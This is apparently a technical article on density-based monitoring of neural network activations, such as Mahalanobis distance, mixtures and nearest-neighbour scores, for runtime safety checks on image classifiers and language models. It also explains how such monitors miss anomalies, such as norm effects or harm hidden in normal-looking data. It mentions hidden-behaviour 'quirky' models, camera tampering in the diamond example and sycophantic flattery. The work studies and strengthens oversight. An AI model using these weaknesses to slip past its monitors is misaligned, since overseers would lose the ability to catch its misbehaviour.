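# Density modelling of neural activations for runtime safety monitoring

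## What the monitor scores and what it compares with

Density modelling of neural activations is a way to detect unusual internal computation in a neural network while it runs. Engineers first run the network on inputs they accept as normal, record some of the numbers it computes, and fit a statistical model to those recordings. In deployment, the monitor takes the same numbers for each new input and computes a single score, which should be high when such numbers were rare in the recordings. The system can respond to a high score by blocking the reply, sending the conversation to a human reviewer or switching to a safer fallback. Researchers have used the method in image classification and now also apply it to the large language models behind chatbots and coding agents.

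### Activations

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, which then passes through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this process as a running sum in the transformer design that most language models share. Each layer computes something from the current vector and adds the result to it, so at any depth the vector equals the token's original vector plus the output of every layer so far. The paper calls this running vector the residual stream. The attention part of each layer copies information from earlier tokens into the current one, so a vector late in a conversation can carry traces of everything before it.

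An activation is the vector that a network computes at one layer for one input or one token. The 8-billion-parameter model in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) has 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers, so it produces 131,072 of these numbers per token and about 131 million for a conversation of 1,000 tokens. That is far too many to model together, so the monitor's designer has to choose which to keep.

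The individual numbers also mean little alone. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole residual stream, along with every weight matrix that reads from or writes to it, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. Checking each of the 4,096 numbers separately would make the monitor depend on an arbitrary choice of axes, so it has to model how the numbers vary together.

### From a density to an alarm

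The recorded activations from normal inputs make up the reference set. A probability density fitted to them is a function p(h) that assigns a non-negative number to every possible activation h. It is large where reference activations crowd together and small where they are sparse, and it integrates to one over the whole space. Multiply p(h) by the volume of a tiny region around h and the result is roughly the probability that a normal activation lands in that region. The density itself is not a probability, and with thousands of dimensions its values become absurdly large or small, which is why people work with its logarithm. The natural anomaly score is

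s(h) = −log p(h),

though any number that should rise as an activation resembles the reference set less will serve. The monitor flags h when s(h) exceeds a threshold t. Engineers pick t with a calibration set, meaning normal inputs that they kept out of the fit.

Suppose a monitor produces these made-up scores for five normal inputs and four anomalous ones:

| Inputs | Anomaly scores | Flagged with threshold 5.5 | Flagged with threshold 8.5 |
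|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Anomalous | 4, 6, 7, 9 | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 |

The false positive rate is the share of normal inputs that the monitor flags. Recall is the share it flags of the inputs it should catch. With a threshold of 5.5, the false positive rate is 20% and recall is 75%. Raising the threshold to 8.5 lowers the false positive rate to 0% and recall to 25%.

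AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a random anomaly scores higher than a random normal input, and it needs no threshold. The anomaly scores higher in 16 of the table's 20 possible pairings, so the AUROC is 0.80. Chance gives 0.5, and a value below 0.5 means that normal inputs tend to score higher than anomalies. AUROC is useful for comparing methods but is a poor guide to deployment. In this example, the monitor misses three in four anomalies if no false alarms are allowed, despite its AUROC of 0.80. A service that handles a million normal conversations a day would raise 10,000 false alarms daily at a false positive rate of 1%, so an operator needs to know the recall at that rate or lower.

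### Why model the normal cases at all

An alternative to density modelling is to train a classifier on examples of the bad behaviour. Guard models classify text. For example, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023), in *Llama Guard*, trained a language model to sort prompts and responses by a taxonomy of safety risks. Supervised probes are small classifiers that take the monitored model's activations as input. According to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), probes began as a diagnostic technique for finding out what information a network's layers hold, and researchers later turned them into safety monitors.

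Probes work very well with enough labels. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) trained one on more than a million labelled chunks of conversations in which an AI agent used tools. The probe caught 93.1% of harmful chunks with a threshold that flagged at most 5% of benign validation conversations, while a separate language model reading the text caught 72.7%. A probe is probably the right choice for anyone who can name the harm and collect that many examples of it.

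The main argument for density models is that they could detect harms nobody has labelled yet. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) introduces MOOD, a benchmark that measures how well guard models detect such harms. The researchers trained guard models on a deliberately narrow set of safe and unsafe conversations, then tested them on seven kinds of failure excluded from that set. At a 1% false positive rate, a guard model built on Gemma 2 9B caught 90.8% of unsafe conversations of the kind it was trained on, but an average of only about 31% across the seven new kinds, and none of the insecure code. A density model needs only normal examples, so in principle new kinds of failure are no harder for it to detect than old ones.

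Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained probes with between one and ten examples of the target behaviour. Using all the negative examples they had (1,750 emails in a spam task, 340 responses in an honesty task), rather than only as many negatives as positives, raised the AUROC of the five best probes by about 0.05 on average. Plentiful normal data can therefore help a supervised method too, and the advantage of a pure density model may shrink as soon as someone verifies a few incidents. Tyagi and Heimersheim warn that spam is an easy concept for a modern model and that success there does not guarantee success on new, complex misbehaviour.

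Training on labelled data doesn't eliminate false alarms either. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that probes for harmful requests flagged 29% to 42% of benign prompts that sounded harmful. A threshold set on one dataset also did not transfer to another.

### The diamond and the cameras

Paul Christiano gave the most ambitious version of the idea in 2022, in the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to reveal what it knows. For example, a model might predict very well what the cameras in a vault holding a diamond will show. Sometimes it predicts a picture of the diamond because the diamond will still be there, and sometimes because a thief will have tampered with the cameras. The predicted picture is the same, so checking the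 output can't distinguish the two cases.

Christiano suggests looking at the reason for the prediction. He would start with a training set in which the diamond really did stay put whenever it appeared to, and find an explanation, in terms of the model's weights, for why the model keeps predicting a diamond on that set. This explanation is the "normal reason". He would then test whether it still accounts for the prediction on a new input.

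The test has to allow for imperfect data. Suppose the diamond can appear safe for several separate reasons, and careful preparation keeps the total probability of the bad reasons in the training set below some small ε. Any group of reasons that covers at least 1 − ε of the appearances could then be the full set of good reasons. The monitor therefore treats a new prediction as suspect if even one such group fails to explain it.

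Christiano points out that this caution can lead the monitor to treat innocent mechanisms like tampering. If the diamond's apparent stability comes from a billion equally common mechanisms and ε is one in a billion, then each innocent mechanism is as rare as tampering, and the test cannot separate them. The problem is worse when the training set contains no robberies. If the model then foils a thief with a clever defence, it has kept the diamond safe for a new reason, and the monitor may treat the defence like tampering.

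Density modelling is a much cruder substitute for this programme. It uses no explanation and checks only whether an activation falls in the same region as earlier ones. It could therefore miss tampering that leaves the activation in that region, or flag an honest prediction whose activation falls outside it. But engineers can already fit a density, whereas ARC was still working out how to define "explanation".

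Monitors for image classifiers are older. *Outside the Box* (Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling, 2019) drew boxes around the neuron values each class produced in training and rejected inputs whose values fell outside them. *Self-Checking Deep Neural Networks in Deployment* (Xiao, Beschastnikh and colleagues, 2021) estimated densities at several layers and raised alarms on 60.56% of wrong predictions and 2.04% of correct ones.

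### Unusual input, unusual processing and harm

Papers in this area often conflate out-of-distribution inputs (OOD, drawn from a different distribution than the reference set), unusual processing by the network, and harmful behaviour. Any of these can occur without the other two.

An input can be unusual without being dangerous or producing unusual activations. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained an image classifier only on airplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The activations for dogs overlapped heavily with those for cats, because training had never required the network to tell them apart. A standard distance score separated dogs from the familiar classes with an AUROC of 0.537, barely above the 0.5 expected by chance.

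Unusual processing by itself turns up in the "quirky" language models that Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, introduced. These models answer correctly when the name Alice appears in the prompt and follow a faulty rule of thumb when the name is Bob. On many questions the faulty rule happens to give the right answer. The question is ordinary and the answer is fine, and only the route between them differs. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, fitted detectors to Alice examples alone and looked at these questions separately. The same kind of distance score reached an average AUROC of 0.828 on Mistral 7B and 0.750 on Llama 3.1 8B. Where Bob's answer did differ from Alice's, the figures were slightly lower, at 0.790 and 0.712. So the detectors were no better at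 catching Bob when it mattered. (A purist could object that the name is part of the input. Alice's test prompts also used names missing from the reference set, which makes a new name as such a poor giveaway, but a detector could still have picked up that a name was Bob-like.)

A density monitor can miss harmful behaviour that is common in its reference data. Feng and colleagues include extreme flattery among their failures. In their example, a user asks whether to skip a check on new spark plugs, and the assistant praises the user's insight and tells them to go ahead. They also note that OpenAI found sycophancy in GPT-4o after deploying it. If an engineer had built a reference set from that model's everyday traffic, the set would have included flattery, so the monitor would have scored further flattery as normal.

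In *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024) propose judging monitors for vision systems by the wrong predictions they catch, because some OOD inputs are harmless and some familiar ones are dangerous. A density over activations measures, at best, how unusual the processing is. Its value for safety depends on how often unusual processing and harm coincide in the system being monitored, which the density does not measure.

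### Choosing what counts as normal

A density model is trained without examples of harm, so most of the human judgement in it goes into choosing the reference set. Any difference between the reference text and the deployment text can raise the score, including a difference in topic, language, format or length.

Feng and colleagues machine-translated harmless conversations into Swahili, a language missing from their reference set. Their guard model alone flagged none of them, but when combined with a distance score on activations, it flagged 98.4%. Adding just 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the reference data reduced this to 7.6%, and average recall over the eight unsafe test sets (the seven unfamiliar kinds plus the familiar one) stayed at 44.8%. This fix works only for harmless novelty that somebody has noticed.

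A mismatch between reference and test inputs is sometimes unavoidable. People can verify a model's answers to easy questions more readily than to hard ones, so both quirky-model studies used easy Alice questions as the reference and hard questions as the test. In Johnston and colleagues' version, this unintentionally changed the balance of labels. In one science dataset, the correct label was "true" for over 99% of the easy examples and "false" for over 99% of the hard test examples, so even normal test inputs were unlike the reference. The original data also used only two names, Alice and Bob. When Johnston and colleagues introduced 16 names of each type, detection improved on modular addition but stayed the same or got worse on every other dataset they compared. They take this as support for their suspicion that the earlier detectors had partly been recognising a name.

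Bad examples in the reference set are also harmful, because fitting the density to them makes the monitor accept inputs it should flag. Henzinger and colleagues kept only training images that the network had classified correctly, and their experiments suggested that the monitor missed fewer novel inputs as a result.

Monitors also differ in which layers they score. Henzinger and colleagues watched layers near the output, assuming that these hold high-level information, and Feng and colleagues used the final hidden layer. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) scores the difference between each layer's vector and the next, which should be small and change smoothly on clean inputs but jump suddenly on attacks, and combines the scores from all layers. Finding the best single layer usually requires testing on known anomalies, which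 a density model is supposed not to need, and different attacks show up at different depths.

A conversation also has many tokens, but the density model needs a single fixed-size vector. That vector can be the last token's activation, the average over all tokens (mean pooling), or the largest value in each coordinate (max pooling). Averaging dilutes rare signals, since five strange tokens in 500 contribute only 1% of the mean. Max pooling keeps extreme values but can produce a vector that matches no single token's activation. Feng and colleagues compared all three on the activations of their guard model. Adding the distance score raised average recall over the same eight test sets from 38.8% to 44.8% with the last token, 40.6% with max pooling and 39.3% with mean pooling. They attribute the last token's advantage to the guard model's training, which attached its safe-or-unsafe output to that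 token, and to its being the only token with access to the whole conversation. The training probably matters more, because in the original pretrained model, whose last token has the same access, last-token activations gave 39.4% and max pooling 40.0%.

The other option is to score every token and then combine the scores. This can catch a problem in the middle of a reply, but a single unusual token may trigger a false alarm. The supervised probes in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) smooth their scores over consecutive tokens to reduce this risk, and a density monitor can do the same.

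Those figures from MOOD also show that the activations need not come from the monitored model. Feng and colleagues got their best result from a guard model that processes the finished conversation. This is useful when the monitored model's activations are inaccessible. However, a second model's activations can reveal that a conversation is strange, but not that the monitored model produced an ordinary-looking sentence for an unusual reason, as in the diamond example.

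*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) fine-tunes a reference model until its activations match those of the suspect model, layer by layer, on benign text. The reference model never trains on the inputs that trigger a hidden behaviour, so the gap between the two sets of activations should stay near zero on ordinary prompts and widen when the suspect model shows that behaviour. This gap is the anomaly score, so the method doesn't need a density model. It does require training and running a second full model.

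## Fitting a Gaussian and measuring Mahalanobis distance

The simplest density model for activations is a multivariate Gaussian, the bell curve extended to many dimensions. Fitting one requires no training, only computing the mean of the reference activations, μ, and their covariance matrix, Σ, which holds the variance of each coordinate and the covariance of every pair. The anomaly score is then the Mahalanobis distance, which P. C. Mahalanobis introduced in 1936.

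### From the density to a distance

For an activation h with d coordinates, the Gaussian density is

p(h) = (2π)^(−d/2) · det(Σ)^(−1/2) · exp(−½ (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)).

The anomaly score is its negative logarithm:

−log p(h) = ½ (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ) + ½ log det(Σ) + (d/2) log(2π).

Only the first term depends on h. Dropping the constants and the factor of ½ doesn't change which inputs score higher than others, and it leaves the squared Mahalanobis distance:

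D²(h) = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ).

Whitening makes this formula easier to picture. Subtract the mean from every activation, rotate the axes to line up with the eigenvectors of Σ (perpendicular directions along which the reference data are uncorrelated), and divide each new coordinate by its standard deviation. The reference data now have variance 1 in every direction, and the Mahalanobis distance is just the ordinary distance from the origin. If yᵢ is the coordinate of h − μ along the i-th eigenvector and λᵢ is the variance in that direction, then

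D²(h) = y₁²/λ₁ + y₂²/λ₂ + … + y_d²/λ_d.

For a Gaussian with its mean at the origin and two independent axes with variances 4 and 0.01, the point (3, 0) has a squared Mahalanobis distance of 3²/4 = 2.25. The point (0, 0.5) is one-sixth as far from the mean in Euclidean distance, but its squared Mahalanobis distance is 0.5²/0.01 = 25. It lies five standard deviations out along an axis where the reference data vary little, while (3, 0) lies 1.5 standard deviations out along the other axis. The fitted density is about 87,000 times higher at (3, 0) than at (0, 0.5).

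Correlated coordinates have a similar effect. If two coordinates each have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.99, the point (1, 1) scores about 1 and the point (1, −1) scores 200. Each coordinate of (1, −1) is ordinary by itself, but the reference data almost never contain that combination.

Rotating all the activations also rotates μ and Σ, which leaves every distance unchanged, so the score doesn't depend on the arbitrary choice of axes in the residual stream. If the data are Gaussian, D² over normal inputs has a mean of d, the number of dimensions, and a standard deviation of √(2d). In a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions, normal inputs therefore score about 4,096, with a standard deviation of about 90.

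### One mean for each class

The activations of an image classifier tend to form a cluster for each class, which a single Gaussian describes badly. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, therefore gave each class c its own mean μ_c and pooled the spread around those means into one shared covariance matrix. The score is the squared distance to the nearest mean:

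s(h) = min over c of (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c).

There is a theoretical reason to think that a trained softmax classifier's activations might be Gaussian within each class. The classifier's last layer computes a linear score for each class from the activation h, and the softmax function turns those scores into probabilities. If each class's activations were Gaussian with a shared covariance Σ, the quadratic term hᵀΣ⁻¹h in Bayes' rule would be the same for every class and would cancel, leaving exactly the softmax formula with linear scores.

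This argument only works in one direction. If some activations became rarer and others more common, by the same factor in every class, the class probabilities at each h would stay the same. But the overall density, which an anomaly score depends on, could change completely. The better support was the empirical finding that assigning each image to its nearest class mean was about as accurate as using the original classifier.

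Lee and colleagues trained a ResNet (a common image classifier) on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and used pictures of house numbers from the SVHN dataset as anomalies. They measured recall at a false positive rate of 5%.

| Score | Recall | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax probability | 32.5% | 0.899 |
| ODIN, an improved softmax score | 86.6% | 0.967 |
| Mahalanobis distance, penultimate layer | 54.5% | 0.939 |
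| The same, with a nudged input | 92.3% | 0.983 |
| The same, combining all layers | 91.5% | 0.984 |
| Both additions | 96.4% | 0.991 |

The plain distance performs worse than ODIN, and most of the method's success came from two additions, nudging the input and combining layers. Nudging changes every pixel slightly in the direction that lowers the score, which tends to lower it more for normal images than for anomalies. It requires an extra backward pass through the network for each input. Lee and colleagues combined layers by summing the layers' distances, using weights they fitted on validation samples.

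Anthony and Kamnitsas (2023), in *On the use of Mahalanobis distance for out-of-distribution detection with neural networks*, point out that fitting those weights requires OOD examples, and that the best weights for one kind of anomaly can worsen detection of another. They trained a ResNet18 to diagnose a lung condition from chest X-rays without medical devices, then tested it on scans with pacemakers. The AUROC was 0.571 at the last hidden layer, where most researchers measure the distance, and 0.751 at the best layer. When they trained on men's scans and tested on women's, a different layer was best, with an AUROC of 0.722 against 0.556 at the last hidden layer.

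They suggest running several detectors at different depths and flagging an input if any detector flags it. This achieved a balanced accuracy of 71.4% on the two tasks together, compared with 68.1% for an optimised weighted sum. However, they chose the thresholds using the same two kinds of anomaly, so an operator could expect at most this accuracy against unknown kinds.

### Which directions carry the signal

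In *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020) doubted that the shared-covariance assumption was even roughly true. A softmax classifier largely compares directions, so the activations of each class stretch out from the origin in a different direction, which means the classes can't share a covariance matrix. Kamoi and Kobayashi suspected that the method worked because it used information that the classifier mostly doesn't use.

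They tested this on a ResNet with 512 activations per image, again with CIFAR-10 as the normal data and house numbers as the anomalies. They separated the nine directions of largest variance, which held about 70% of the total, from the other 503. A simple classifier using only the top nine was 94.1% accurate, the same as with all 512, while one using the other 503 was only 20.5% accurate. For anomaly detection, the top nine gave an AUROC of 0.881, lower than the 0.941 from the other 503 and the 0.939 from the full distance. House numbers varied more than normal images even in directions where normal images hardly varied, and dividing by a tiny λᵢ magnifies those deviations. Ordinary Euclidean distance, which doesn't divide by λᵢ, reached only 0.893.

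Kamoi and Kobayashi also fitted one Gaussian to all the images, ignoring the class labels, and again got 0.939. This is useful for language models, where a reference set usually has no classes. Combining the distance with ODIN helps, apparently because they use different information. With a DenseNet classifier trained on CIFAR-100 (similar photographs in 100 classes) and tested on images from TinyImageNet, ODIN had an AUROC of 0.852, the single Gaussian 0.976 and the two together 0.989.

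*A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* (Ren, Fort et al., 2021) reports what looks like the opposite result on a harder task. The normal data came from CIFAR-100 and the anomalies from CIFAR-10, whose photographs look much the same but show different classes. The anomalies stood out in the 120 directions of largest variance, but in the remaining directions normal and anomalous images had similar distances on average. Since D² adds up all the directions, these uninformative terms obscured the difference, and the AUROC was 0.750.

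Their fix is the relative Mahalanobis distance. Alongside the class Gaussians, they fit a background Gaussian to all the training data without labels, and subtract its squared distance D₀²:

s(h) = min over c of [D_c²(h) − D₀²(h)].

The class Gaussian and the background Gaussian are nearly identical in directions that don't distinguish the classes, so their terms cancel there. The AUROC rose to 0.811, and in a simulation with only one informative dimension, it rose from 0.831 to 1.

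Up to constants, the subtraction is also the log of the ratio of the density under the best-fitting class to the density under the background. Earlier work found that raw densities from generative models can fail to detect anomalies and that such ratios do better.

I don't think the two analyses conflict as much as they seem to. House numbers are very different from anything in CIFAR-10, whereas the two CIFAR sets are similar. The cut-offs also differ, so directions 10 to 120 count as low-variance in one analysis and high-variance in the other. In *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2025) recomputed the distance on many image models using only the first or last directions of the spectrum. Some models needed just a few high-variance directions, some needed most of the spectrum, and one vision transformer did best with mostly low-variance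 directions. An engineer therefore can't decide in advance which directions to discard.

The benefit of the relative distance also depends on the model. Ren and colleagues used BERT, a language model, to detect user requests outside a fixed list of intents. With the pretrained model, using the relative distance instead of the plain one raised the AUROC from 0.755 to 0.920. After they fine-tuned BERT on the normal requests, the plain distance reached 0.979 and the relative distance 0.976. They conjecture that fine-tuning had removed most of the uninformative features. On DNA sequences, however, the relative distance still raised a fine-tuned model's AUROC from 0.559 to 0.720.

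Their DNA experiments also showed that detection can get worse as the classifier improves. Between training steps 50,000 and 500,000, a small network's test accuracy rose from 82.2% to 85.7%, while the plain distance's AUROC fell from 0.662 to 0.531. The relative distance improved along with accuracy. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025) also found that the plain distance performs poorly on anomalies close to the normal data.

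A monitor without class labels can't use the relative distance unmodified, because the class Gaussian and the background Gaussian would be the same and every score would be zero. It would need to fit the background Gaussian to broader data, such as general text when the reference set is coding sessions.

### When the activations are not Gaussian

Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, tried to explain why the distance works well on some image models and badly on others that classify equally well. They used models trained on ImageNet, which has over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, and measured how many anomalies each detector missed when its threshold was set to flag 5% of normal images. (Image researchers usually call this miss rate the false positive rate, because they count normal inputs as the positives.) On NINCO, a set of OOD images checked to contain no ImageNet classes,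 the distance missed 31.3% of images with one vision transformer and 58.2% with SwinV2-B, a more accurate classifier.

The method assumes that each class's activations are Gaussian and that all classes have the same covariance. Müller and Hein tested both assumptions.

SwinV2-B's activations have 1,024 dimensions. If a class were Gaussian in that many dimensions, its activations would all have nearly the same norm, or length, because random variation across the coordinates mostly averages out. The squared norm would be close to ‖μ‖² plus the sum of the variances. Müller and Hein sampled from the fitted Gaussians and found little variation in norm, as expected. The real norms varied far more, both between and within classes, and had heavy tails, meaning that extreme values were much more common than in a Gaussian. Quantile plots, which compare the data's percentiles in a given direction with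 a Gaussian's, also showed heavy tails. The vision transformer that had done well came close to a Gaussian on both checks.

One test for a shared covariance is to take the difference between each class's variance and the pooled variance, divide it by the pooled variance, and average the square over all directions and classes. The result was 0.26 for SwinV2-B and 0.05 for the well-behaved transformer. The square roots give the typical difference from the pooled variance in a given direction, which was about 50% for SwinV2-B and 22% for the transformer.

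These violations matter because they make the anomaly score depend on the activation's norm. In SwinV2-B, activations with large norms got high scores and those with small norms got low ones, whether or not the image was normal. Müller and Hein confirmed this by rescaling the anomalies' activations without changing their direction. The detector caught every anomaly when the norms were doubled and missed every one when they were halved. Even the zero vector passed as normal, although the model is supposed to describe tight clusters around class means. This can happen because the average squared distance of the training activations from their own class means is 1,024, the number of dimensions. The zero vector therefore passes as long as some class mean's squared distance from the origin is not much larger than that.

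It also explains why Mahalanobis detectors often accept plain black images and synthetic noise, a weakness that earlier researchers had noticed. These inputs produce small activations in many networks.

### Scaling activations to unit length

The fix is to divide every activation h by its norm ‖h‖ before computing the means, the covariance and the distances, so that all activations lie on a sphere of radius 1. For SwinV2-B, this reduced the variance mismatch from 0.26 to 0.12 and brought the quantile plots closer to what a Gaussian would produce. The false alarms, which made up 5% of normal images, also spread across more classes, from 634 to 728 of the 1,000.

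Müller and Hein tested the fix on 44 ImageNet models and five sets of anomalies. These are miss rates at a 5% false positive rate, averaged over the five sets:

| Model | Plain distance | Plain, unit length | Relative distance | Relative, unit length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SwinV2-B | 41.6% | 26.7% | 36.9% | 30.6% |
| EVA02-L (lowest miss rate) | 19.7% | 17.7% | 21.1% | 20.4% |
| ResNet50, contrastive training | 95.5% | 44.5% | 90.2% | 63.7% |
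| ResNet50 | 49.5% | 52.0% | 62.5% | 70.4% |
| ViT-B, "augreg" training | 25.7% | 28.3% | 30.8% | 31.5% |
| ViT-L, "augreg" training | 21.0% | 23.9% | 25.2% | 25.8% |
| Average of all 44 | 42.5% | 34.9% | 41.8% | 38.9% |

Scaling to unit length improved the plain distance on 41 of the 44 models, all but the last three in the table. Part of the average gain comes from one extreme case, the contrastively trained ResNet50, but the gain is still about 6.6 percentage points without it. Scaling also helped with synthetic noise. SwinV2-B had failed 10 of 17 noise tests, missing at least 10% of the images in each, and afterwards it failed none. ConvNeXt-B, however, went only from 16 failures to 15.

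Two of the exceptions are transformers trained with augreg, a recipe that combines data augmentation and regularisation. Their norms were already well behaved, so there was little to fix, but different fine-tuning can undo this. Another model started from an augreg checkpoint but was fine-tuned with a different learning rate and different augmentations. It became slightly more accurate, but the plain distance missed 54.2% of anomalies instead of 25.7%. Anyone who fine-tunes a monitored model should therefore refit the Gaussian and test the monitor again, even if the architecture hasn't changed.

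The average of 34.9% is the best of all the methods that Müller and Hein compared, but it is still poor for a safety monitor, because it means missing about a third of anomalies while flagging one normal input in twenty. With unit length, the average miss rate was even higher, at 42.9%, on NINCO, which researchers have cleaned of images that belong to ImageNet classes. Some of the other anomaly sets still contain such images, which count as misses even though a good detector should accept them.

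Later results suggest that scaling activations to unit length is a sensible default but not always the best choice. Janiak and colleagues found that it lowered the average miss rate on 12 transformer classifiers only from 37.2% to 36.0%. They generalise the scaling to h/‖h‖^β, where β = 0 leaves the activation unchanged and β = 1 gives it unit length. The best β varied widely between models and between anomaly sets, and was sometimes negative, which increases differences in norm.

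They also propose a way to choose β without any anomalies. For each candidate value, they rescale the normal data and estimate how many directions the data spread in around a typical point. They multiply this estimate by a measure of how steeply the within-class variances fall from the largest to the smallest, then pick the β at which the product has its clearest peak or dip. This reduced the average miss rate to 35.3%, a small gain for the extra work.

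*MahaVar* (2026) keeps the scaling to unit length and uses the spread of an image's distances to the class means as well as the smallest distance. A normal image tends to be much closer to one class mean than to the rest, so the spread helps to identify it.

### What unit length discards

After normalisation, two activations that point in the same direction get the same score, however different their norms, so the monitor can't detect an anomaly that produces activations with ordinary directions but unusually large norms. Müller and Hein found that natural OOD images often produce activations with larger norms than normal images do, while noise tends to produce smaller norms. The norm therefore carries some information, but the plain distance uses it badly, because a small norm tends to make the distance smaller and the input look more normal.

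Discarding the norm may lose less information in language models. In most of them, each layer rescales the residual stream to a standard size before using it, so the layer's computation depends mainly on direction. The norm still affects how far the layer's output can turn the residual stream vector. To keep this information, an operator could use the norm as a separate score and flag unusually large or small values.

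### Dropping the single Gaussian

Even with well-behaved norms, a single Gaussian can describe only one ellipsoidal cloud. Suppose the normal data form two equal clusters on a line, centred at −10 and 10, each with variance 1. The fitted Gaussian has mean 0 and variance 101. The midpoint between the clusters, where there is no data, gets a score of 0, the lowest possible, while the centre of each cluster gets about 1.

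A Gaussian mixture solves this by adding up several Gaussians, each with its own weight π_k, mean and covariance:

p(h) = π₁ N(h; μ₁, Σ₁) + … + π_K N(h; μ_K, Σ_K).

If each cluster has its own component, the point halfway between them is 10 standard deviations from both and scores very high. The class-conditional distance of Lee and colleagues is close to a mixture in which all the components share a covariance and only the nearest one determines the score. A full mixture should help when normal traffic consists of a few distinct kinds, such as prose, code and tables, whose clusters have different shapes, and there is plenty of data for each kind.

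On ImageNet, with unit-length activations, the mixture missed 56.3% of anomalies on average over the same 44 models, far more than the shared-covariance distance. A likely reason is that ImageNet has only a little over 1,000 images per class from which to estimate a covariance matrix that, in 1,024 dimensions, has 524,800 distinct entries.

Nearest-neighbour distance doesn't assume that the normal data have a particular shape. The score is the distance from h to its k-th closest reference activation, where the engineer chooses k. This should help when the normal data are curved or irregular. If they form a ring, a Gaussian fitted to them gives its lowest anomaly score to the empty centre, even though the nearest reference activation is a full radius away.

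Nearest-neighbour scoring with Euclidean distance treats all directions alike, so a small but very unusual departure in a low-variance direction hardly changes the score. Kamoi and Kobayashi found such departures very informative. In Müller and Hein's tests, nearest-neighbour distance with k = 1,000 missed 48.9% of anomalies on average, and the unit-length Mahalanobis distance beat it on all 44 models. Whitening the activations before searching for neighbours would combine the two ideas, but would again require estimating a covariance matrix.

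Nearest-neighbour distance also applies one threshold everywhere, which works badly when some kinds of normal data are much more varied than others. Suppose neighbours are typically 0.1 apart in a cluster of boilerplate code and 2 apart in a cluster of ordinary prose. An activation at distance 1 from the boilerplate is very unusual for that cluster, but any threshold high enough to accept the prose will also accept this activation.

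The local outlier factor corrects for this by comparing each activation with its own neighbours. It estimates the density around a point as one divided by the average distance to its k nearest neighbours, with some smoothing for very close pairs. The score is the average density around the neighbours divided by the density around the point. Normal points score about 1 in both clusters, and the stray activation near the boilerplate scores about 10. This should help most when the reference set mixes repetitive and varied material. However, if k is larger than the number of examples in a small but legitimate cluster, some of each point's neighbours will come from elsewhere, and the monitor may flag the whole cluster.

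## Estimating the fit in thousands of dimensions

To compute the Mahalanobis distance, an engineer has to estimate a mean and a covariance matrix from the reference set. In a residual stream with 4,096 coordinates, the covariance matrix has about 8.4 million distinct entries, and errors in them distort the score of every new input. Even with perfect estimates, random variation in the other directions can hide a real change along a few.

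### How many activations a covariance matrix needs

With n reference activations h₁, …, h_n and their average h̄, the sample covariance matrix is

S = [(h₁ − h̄)(h₁ − h̄)ᵀ + … + (h_n − h̄)(h_n − h̄)ᵀ] / (n − 1).

Once their mean is subtracted, n activations span at most n − 1 dimensions. If n is no larger than d, the number of coordinates, the reference set has zero variance in at least one direction. The covariance matrix S then has no inverse, and the distance formula would divide by zero. A 4,096-dimensional fit therefore needs at least 4,097 activations.

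With slightly more than the minimum number of activations, S has an inverse, but a very noisy one. Ledoit and Wolf (2004) show in *A well-conditioned estimator for large-dimensional covariance matrices* that the largest eigenvalues of S tend to be too large and the smallest too small. The eigenvectors of S are the directions in which this sample happened to vary most and least, so chance exaggerates both extremes. Inverting S then magnifies the errors in the smallest eigenvalues.

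Suppose the true variance is 1 in every direction, with d = 4,096 and n = 10,000. The estimated variances then range from about 0.13 to 2.69, according to the Marchenko–Pastur law, a standard result about random matrices. New normal activations still have variance 1 in the direction with the estimate of 0.13, so that direction adds about 7.7 to their scores on average instead of 1.

The reference activations don't reveal the problem, because S came from them. Their average squared distance is always exactly d(n − 1)/n, however bad the fit. For a new activation from the same Gaussian, two corrections apply. Error in the estimated mean multiplies the expected score by 1 + 1/n, and error in the inverse covariance multiplies it by (n − 1)/(n − d − 2). The expected squared distance is therefore

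d(n² − 1) / (n(n − d − 2)).

These are the values for d = 4,096, along with the Marchenko–Pastur range when every true variance is 1:

| Reference activations | Mean score, reference activations | Mean score, new normal activations | Estimated variances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 4,095 | 22,705 | 0.009 to 3.63 |
| 10,000 | 4,096 | 6,940 | 0.13 to 2.69 |
| 100,000 | 4,096 | 4,271 | 0.64 to 1.45 |
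| 1,000,000 | 4,096 | 4,113 | 0.88 to 1.13 |

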